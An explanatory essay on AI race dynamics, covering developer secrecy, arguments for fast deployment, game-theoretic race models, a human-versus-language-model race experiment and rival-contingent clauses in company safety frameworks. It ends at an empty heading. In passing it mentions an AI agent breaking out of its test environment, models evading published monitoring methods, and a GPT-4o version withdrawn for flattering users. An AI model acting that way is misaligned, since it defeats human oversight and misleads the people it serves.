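# Competition and Secrecy Among AI Developers, and the Case for Deploying Fast

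## Who is racing, what is kept secret and why speed has defenders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. In the United States those companies are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok), which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. DeepSeek and Alibaba are the most prominent Chinese developers. Each company wants to build the strongest model first, and governments compete too, chiefly those of the United States and China. Developers and states gain by being first and fear what will happen if a rival gets there before them. These incentives are usually called "race dynamics". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also applies the term to both developers and states, and includes in its definition the greater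 risk that they release unsafe and error-prone systems.

The companies compete for customers, money, staff and computing power. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Listing first gives a company an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026).

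Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares, gives some idea of how the pressure looks from inside. The company warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the same filing. In his reading, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. (Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so neither statement is a simple report of what Anthropic's managers believe.)

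Between states, most of the talk of a race comes from the American side. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the ablest people. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Both statements appear in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Trump has also said that the United States leads China "by a lot", in a clip that opens Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), though estimates of that lead vary a good deal with who measures it and how. China's intentions are harder to read, but Rendall and colleagues judge that Beijing does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human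 ability. If so, the contest may exist partly because Americans have persuaded themselves that it does.

The race between companies and the race between nations intensify each other. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which ties his company's freedom to act to the national interest. Officials who see AI as a contest between nations have a reason to lift restraints on their own companies, and the Trump administration has promised to do so. Commercial competition also puts pressure on states. Companies now lead most of the advanced work, on timelines that governments do not set. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps warns that a corporate misstep could therefore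 set off an escalation between states that no government had chosen.

### Why a race can cost safety

A company that delays a release to test its model for dangerous behaviour may lose customers to a less careful rival that releases first. But if a model does harm, much of that harm falls on people outside the company. For example, Bengio and colleagues point out that when someone uses AI to make a fake intimate image, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

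The risk of catastrophe has the same structure on a larger scale. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economist's formal model of the race, Gan (2026) describes each lab as gaining from arriving earlier but bearing only part of the hazard that its speed adds. If three equal labs share the danger, each has reason to count about a third of the hazard it creates for the industry, and no reason to count what the public would lose. Slowing down alone also gains a lab little, because the others keep most of their pace. The worst outcome is called a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its safety effort because the others do or might.

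OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Two years later Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, found that leading companies typically described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. The comparison is loose, since holding a model back for months is different from letting outsiders test it for months. Brundage grants that some of the change reflects better-organised testing, but argues that better testing should have left fewer known faults in released models. He points to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered its users. This example suggests that competition caused the lapse but falls well short of proving it.

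The mechanism also does not have to determine the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliability among the things that can alter it. Courts can make careless companies pay damages, rivals can agree on common standards, and customers pay for systems that work. According to one comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, developers will also want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn on all of them at once.

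### What companies release, and what they publish about it

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether through public release, in the military or inside the company that built it. The last is called internal deployment, and researchers disagree about what it covers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) follows earlier work in limiting the term to systems that the developer keeps exclusively for itself. Under that definition, a model stops being internally deployed the day it goes on sale, even if it still writes the company's training code. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include models that outsiders can also use, so long as the company gives them privileged work such as AI research, safety testing or generating training data. Their approach makes more sense for questions of risk, since a model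 with access to the company's own systems is no less dangerous when customers can use it too.

Most of what companies tell the public appears in two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. Frameworks usually take an if-then form. For example, if a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must tighten its security before going further. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count, and the documents differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model reaches a danger threshold. A system card is released with a particular model and describes its tests and known risks. Because it accompanies a release, it can miss internal uses unrelated to the model on sale,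 so Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports on internal deployment, whether or not there is a launch.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models are well-known examples, and OpenAI released two in August 2025. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because the developer does not release the training code and data. Researchers and small firms can study and adapt these models, including for languages and regions that large companies neglect. Rivals can also study them for free. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and the developer can never recall the copies.

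### Four kinds of secrecy

Competing companies keep some things secret, sometimes for good reasons. It helps to consider four of these things separately, because the arguments for hiding one are often poor arguments for hiding another.

The strongest case for secrecy concerns methods and model weights. A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets, for almost nothing, a model that cost its developer a fortune, and can also remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but Brundage cites reports that a hacker got into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. Methods deserve some protection because competitors would copy them. The case is less clear when a company refuses to describe its training data, since it may be protecting its methods or avoiding questions about copyrighted material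 it had no licence to use.

Secrecy about the capabilities of unreleased models is harder to judge. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for its own use six months before the public did, and that newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, also seem to have been used inside their companies before release. Companies may keep more models internal in the future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models able to do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, a small sample, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The researchers' reasons for expecting secrecy were that an in-house model speeds up the company's own research, while a public one lets competitors train cheaper models on its outputs.

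Disclosure could also make the race worse. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may hurry to move a large share of its computing power to internal AI research if it learns that a competitor has done so. But a government cannot prepare for a capability it doesn't know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also questioned whether companies assess internal models as thoroughly as the ones they release. Practice has changed somewhat since then. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for stress-testing before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely among its own staff, and in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the outside evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models.

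Publishing exactly how a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model would help anyone who wanted to evade it, perhaps including the model. Describing how a company trains a model to behave would help an attacker much less, and disclosing that a safety test took place, or that the model did badly on it, would help less still. A company that withholds a bad result is mostly protecting its reputation. But if companies had to publish what they found, some might stop looking closely at their practices.

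After an incident, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment, a company has a fair reason to keep quiet while it fixes the vulnerability, and to leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack or expose a victim's data. Its other reasons for secrecy are weaker, largely to avoid embarrassment and the likely attention of regulators. Outsiders who never hear of incidents cannot tell how common or serious they are.

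Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public summaries and sharing the sensitive detail only with regulators or trusted evaluators, under confidentiality. This removes much of the conflict between secrecy and disclosure, because rivals and attackers learn little. The company still runs the risk that a regulator dislikes what it reads, but objecting to that risk is an objection to oversight rather than a defense of trade secrets.

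### The arguments for speed, and the reply

Those who think a rival state must not get ahead argue that China will not slow down if the United States does. They say the first country to reach AGI might gain an economic and military advantage that nobody could reverse, and that it would be better for a democracy to hold it than an authoritarian government. In their view, restraint by one side would change who wins without removing the danger. Kreps makes a less familiar case for moving fast. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have and assume the worst. A faster race that rivals could observe would shorten that period.

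Armed forces have their own case for deploying AI fast. A military edge is an advantage in fighting or deterring war that comes from using AI sooner or better than an opponent. An army that takes hours to do what its opponent's software does in seconds may not get a second chance. Soldiers later suffer the consequences of slow procurement and risk aversion that looked prudent in peacetime. Even Brundage, who wrote "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", expects the disadvantages of delaying, and of being much more cautious than other states, to become intolerable.

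The innovation argument is that delay would hurt people. AI already does useful work in healthcare, science and education. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think it likely that continued scaling would bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". If they are even half right, during a year's delay people would die of diseases that a later medicine would have cured, and poor countries would stay poorer than they needed to be. Regulators who act before the evidence is in may also entrench measures that do not work, a risk that Bengio and colleagues weigh against that of waiting too long.

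Opponents of racing answer that it may well fail to achieve its aims. Rendall and colleagues name three risks: a rival may overtake the country that started the race, fear of a shifting balance of power may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI itself, in which case it hardly matters which country built it. Some opponents also reject the premise that China would race on regardless. Alvin Wang Graylin calls that claim "complete BS" on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

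One proposed solution is a transparency agreement, in which companies or states commit to disclose capabilities, tests or incidents to each other, to inspectors or to the public. Such an agreement need not slow anyone down, and it would let each party see whether its fears about the others were true. It depends on verification, a way to check that each party is keeping its promises without exposing all its secrets. Kreps and Brundage come closest to agreeing on this point. Her case for speed works only if rivals can watch each other's progress, and his case for restraint needs much the same visibility, but they disagree about whether racing rivals would ever allow it.

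In each of the eight cases below, most of them from 2025 and 2026, a company or government had to decide how fast to release AI or how much to reveal, and competition, secrecy, national security or the promise of innovation was a factor. The cases cover both companies and governments because an argument that holds for one may fail for the other. Anthropic is a party to several, and its account of itself deserves the same suspicion as OpenAI's or the Pentagon's. These cases cannot show how often competition outweighs safety, because quiet decisions leave little trace and the best-kept secrets remain unknown.

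## What models and laboratory games say about racing

It is hard to know what a real company would have done without competitors, so economists and political scientists model a simplified race, change one feature at a time, and work out what self-interested players would do. Their models give different results on some important questions, including whether rivals should know more about each other, usually because of an assumption that looks minor at first.

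### How much safety a head start buys

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise, a disaster hits every team.

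A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − d, because it has to make up the gap by giving up precautions. It would then win, and its AI would be safe with a probability of about s − d, so undercutting is worth about s − d. If the follower concedes instead, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). The follower stops wanting to undercut when the two are equal:

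s − d = s(1 − e), which gives s = d/e.

Armstrong and colleagues state the same result, with a cap at 1, and leave out most of the steps.

With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the highest s the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.4. At that level, the follower gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by conceding, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would undercut, because that would give it almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for conceding. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time, even though the follower never overtakes. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

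If enmity rises to 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster goes up to 80 percent. A follower that hostile gets nothing from conceding and would take any chance of winning, however slim, so the leader can give up no more than its head start for safety. A leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe. We can therefore infer little about safety from the size of a lead without also knowing how much the follower minds losing.

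Adding teams usually raises the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Risk falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting, because teams then gain less by skimping on safety. But the model leaves out a great deal, since teams choose once and cannot react, luck plays no part, and the race has a single finish line.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

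Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all teams' capabilities. Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous and is usually the safest. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster under complete ignorance, 33 percent when teams know only their own capability, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public.

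A team that knows only its own strength takes large risks only if it is weak. A weak team can win only if its rival is also weak, which is fairly unlikely. When everything is public, the leader takes large risks whenever the rival is close behind, even if both teams are very strong.

The result was always conditional, though. If we halve both the enmity and the range of capabilities, openness becomes safer, with a risk of 42 percent when everything is public and 56 percent when teams know only their own strength.

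*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The racers are states, and the state with the better score usually, but not always, wins. A race's "decisiveness" is how reliably the better score wins. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the formula d/e holds again. When decisiveness is lower, cutting corners gives a less certain advantage, and states do less of it.

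Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they learn that they are close. In less decisive races, the first effect outweighs the second. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 77 percent of the time, by their formula.

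Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a race's decisiveness is hard to measure, but they expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Training a larger model by familiar methods seems to fit that description, which suggests that openness may not always calm the AI race. However, AI companies compete repeatedly, and one that finishes second in the spring can finish first in the autumn, which makes the race less decisive than a single contest would be.

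The paper also gives historical examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds within two years. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev's boast, which nobody could check, sped up a race that accurate information would probably have slowed. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it made a neglected American satellite programme urgent. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because they were chosen to match its predictions.

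### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that players may race towards a possible disaster however bad it is, contrary to what many people assume. In the paper's model, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays an investment cost, and collects the prize if the AI is safe. The follower gets little or none of the prize. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second.

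Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes the whole prize. Going first is better than going second when the prize exceeds 1.25. If each player would lose 10 in a catastrophe, a player expects to gain from deploying only when the prize exceeds 3.75. If each would lose 100, the prize has to exceed 26.25. When the prize is between 1.25 and the higher threshold, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose more by coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

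Racing gets worse if each company believes its own AI is safer than its rivals'. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and a company believes its AI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's. Going first then appears to reduce the expected loss by 5, which is more than the cost of deployment. The company would deploy even an AI with no commercial value to keep the rival from going first. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If each of them believes their own company is the most careful, at least some of them are mistaken, and they all hurry to deploy.

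Tan proposes making the developer liable for the catastrophe, or sharing the prize so that coming second is tolerable. If the two players split the prize equally, neither has a reason to rush. Liability is the weaker remedy, since damages would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, and no company could pay that. Tan argues that the threat would still deter developers, because they cannot tell beforehand whether anyone would survive to sue them after a failure.

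The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway, and just as unsafely. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that does not launch keeps the peace.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that two states can prevent a catastrophe if both pause. Racing towards superintelligence carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. If the states think the harm from losing control would be small compared with the benefit of winning, both race. If they expect greater harm, both may prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other. If they expect still greater harm, each pauses purely out of self-interest. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, and when there is some doubt about whether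 superintelligence is possible.

This shows that a moratorium could be rational, but not that one is close. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control. Polls of American voters are weak evidence of what the US or Chinese government would give up. Two of the authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for this kind of moratorium.

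*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their own profits and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the most capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it gets ahead, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms would choose pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability without stopping them.

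When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed whatever happens is not. In between, both are equilibria. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and this middle range covers hazard rates from 0.5 to 1. At a rate of 0.9, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its starting profit and permanent racing about 0.345, so both would rather pace. But a firm that slows down against a rival that never will does slightly worse than if it had kept racing. In the middle range, then, two selfish firms can pace without a government forcing them to, or get stuck in a race that neither wants.

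In this model, greater danger does encourage restraint, as do patience and faster safety research. Unlike in Tan's model, the danger depends on the most advanced AI in existence, so a leader who slows down reduces it, at least until someone catches up. That seems realistic for a company at the front, but Tan's assumption is closer to the truth for a company in third place, which can stop altogether and hardly change the risk.

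Laggards are a problem for several of these models. In one region of Roussel and colleagues' model, the front-runner pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, avoids risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, describing work by the same team, report that when hostility is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. That conflicts with d/e, in which a bigger lead always increases safety.

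### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to try it

Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms over two periods. Each firm has an AI that might be unsafe. It can release the AI at once, which shows everyone whether it is safe, or spend the first period testing it, which gives a less reliable answer. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market. The firms pay for only part of the harm they cause, and their products are similar, so a fault in one makes a fault in the other more likely.

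Both firms may release too early because each fears losing the market. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because being first is valuable only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, and if one of two similar products is safe, the other probably is too.

Firms can also wait too long to release when testing is poor and their products are very similar. Each firm can then learn what it needs by letting its rival go first, and if both wait, neither releases, even though they would do better to release together. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and finally to not releasing at all, which they would also choose if they could coordinate. In some cases each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, although holding back would also have been an equilibrium. Choi and colleagues call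 this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

They recommend setting liability so that each firm's share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. That would align the industry as a whole with the public interest, but the firms would still race each other. To stop the race, governments would have to reduce the advantage of going first or regulate releases directly.

The model assumes that a company can prevent any further harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. This is reasonable for a chatbot that flatters its users, but it fails for open-weight models and irreversible disasters. Letting someone release the product to see what happens is much less attractive in those cases.

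### People and language models in the same race

These models assume that players calculate well. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a race game, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company that raced against another participant's, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

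Only the winner then risked losing everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. They also expected an earlier test of each person's willingness to take risks to predict how that person would play, but it did not. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But the groups played months apart and differed a lot in other ways (about 69 percent of the 10 percent group were South African, against 23 percent of the 60 percent group), and the gap in Unsafe choices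 was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for such differences.

When the researchers looked for patterns, the clearest was that people tended to do what their opponent had just done. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice more than doubled after the opponent had played Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates went in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and do not establish causes.

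The rules also make a small amount of Unsafe play very attractive. In a nine-round game in the 90 percent group, against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half of it, at a 10 percent risk of losing everything. This race is as decisive as possible in Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, because a lead of half a step decides it. The winner's recklessness also never harms the loser, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

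In August 2026 a group that included both researchers ran the same game with language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

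The averages hide how differently the models and people played. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people's choices hardly changed between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Each model mostly kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while the human players covered nearly the full range.

The table does not reliably rank the models by safety. When Pham and colleagues told a model that it was playing a cautious or a risk-loving executive, its rate of Unsafe play differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the two extremes. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time.

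In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe more often with each added player, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is not a clean test of whether extra competitors make a race more reckless.

### What to disclose, and to whom

If players copy what they see, their choices depend a good deal on what is visible to them. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies only to information about each racer's capability. It is not a reason to hide a failed safety test from the people who could fix the problem. It also comes from a model in which teams choose once and cannot respond to each other.

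Once firms can respond, the same information can sustain a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a company's internal AI stays hidden until deployment, a firm that has promised to pace can race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out. With the same figures as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formulas make pacing worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, and approaches 0.417 as the delay grows. If the rival takes longer than about 0.6 time units to notice, cheating is worth more than pacing and the slowdown collapses.

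Prompt disclosure affects whether the firms can sustain pacing only when the risk is in a middle range. If the risk is low enough, no amount of openness produces pacing, and if it is high enough, the firms can sustain pacing however long disclosure is delayed. The model's units of delay do not correspond to months, so they cannot be used to set a reporting deadline.

The two models conflict less than they appear to. If close rivals have no agreement, telling them exactly how close they are may only make them speed up, but the same information is useful once each has promised to slow down if the other does. The confidential route that Charnock and colleagues propose would be enough for this, though arms control shows that inspection creates security problems of its own.

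A laboratory that warns of a dangerous capability in its model also reveals to rivals that it has built a model with that capability. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets outsiders protect themselves, for example by patching software, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, since dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Ding's motivating example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Ding adds that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

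In the model, the competitor sometimes speeds up after a warning even though it fully believes the warning. The laboratories furthest along have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. A government that relies on voluntary warnings will therefore hear least from the laboratories whose warnings it most needs. This result depends on the competitor being able to catch up, since news of an unreachable lead would discourage it instead.

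Ding finds that paying a laboratory to issue warnings reduces the risk of an accident only when the laboratory itself has little to lose from one, and even then only up to a limit. Suppose a competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy raises the laboratory's total return from reporting by 50%, the laboratory issues 50% more warnings, but the competitor speeds up after 75% of them instead of 50%, and so speeds up 2.25 times as often. Checking the published warnings would not reveal this, because the mix of advanced and less advanced laboratories issuing them stays the same.

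Voluntary warnings make everyone safer on balance when laboratories get no outside reward for issuing them. A laboratory whose only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too will do so only when the protection is worth more than the extra racing. A confidential channel alongside the public one also helps, because some advanced laboratories use it and competitors then race less in response to public warnings. A warning provokes rivals least if it describes the hazard and leaves out the benchmark scores, but Anthropic's announcement included both.

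Developers can also trade disclosure for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The pact is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping to it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it can prevent a race only for certain gaps between the leader and the laggard.

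## Company safety policies that change when competitors move ahead

In most of the models above, one racer's caution depends on what the others do. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, similarly allow each company to take fewer precautions if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The frameworks differ on how far the company can reduce its precautions, who must approve the change and whether the public would find out.

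### What the frameworks allow

The most explicit clause of this kind is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025. If a rival develops or releases a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable protection, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area of risk. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model would significantly increase an existing kind of severe risk, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards even during development.

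OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the revision.

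A less conspicuous passage in OpenAI's policy may matter more. When the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough, it also considers what rivals have released and how well they protected it. The policy doesn't require OpenAI to announce anything at this stage, so a rival's carelessness could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without anyone invoking the clause.

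Anthropic made the strictest promise and then gave much of it up. Its policy used to imply that it would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable, though a footnote always allowed an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how that exception widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could do so if another company was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

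The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the promise to pause. The current version, dated July 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These include protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

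Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could replace its entire research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors near that level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. If a competitor without strong safeguards is close behind, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider it. This resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes safety precautions only as far as its head start allows.

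The July revision also clarified the test for faster progress. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. This narrows one of the two ways a promised delay could be triggered.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes rivals into account throughout, though it has no single clause about them. Under the framework, if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also lower its recommended security for model weights if comparable models are less well protected. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions lose much of their value if others do not take them.

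| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| What a careless rival can affect | The safeguards required in that area | Whether to proceed although AI's overall risk is high | Whether misuse safeguards and weight security are adequate |
| Minimum the company keeps | Better protection than the rival's | Its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | No fixed minimum, though matching rivals' security can be enough |
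| Who decides | Company leadership | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role | An internal governance body |
| Does the public learn of it? | Yes, if OpenAI invokes the clause | Yes, in a risk report that Anthropic may redact | These passages do not require it |

All three texts appear to remain in use. In 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties, and said it would keep using the older framework as well.

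### When a rival's carelessness is a good excuse

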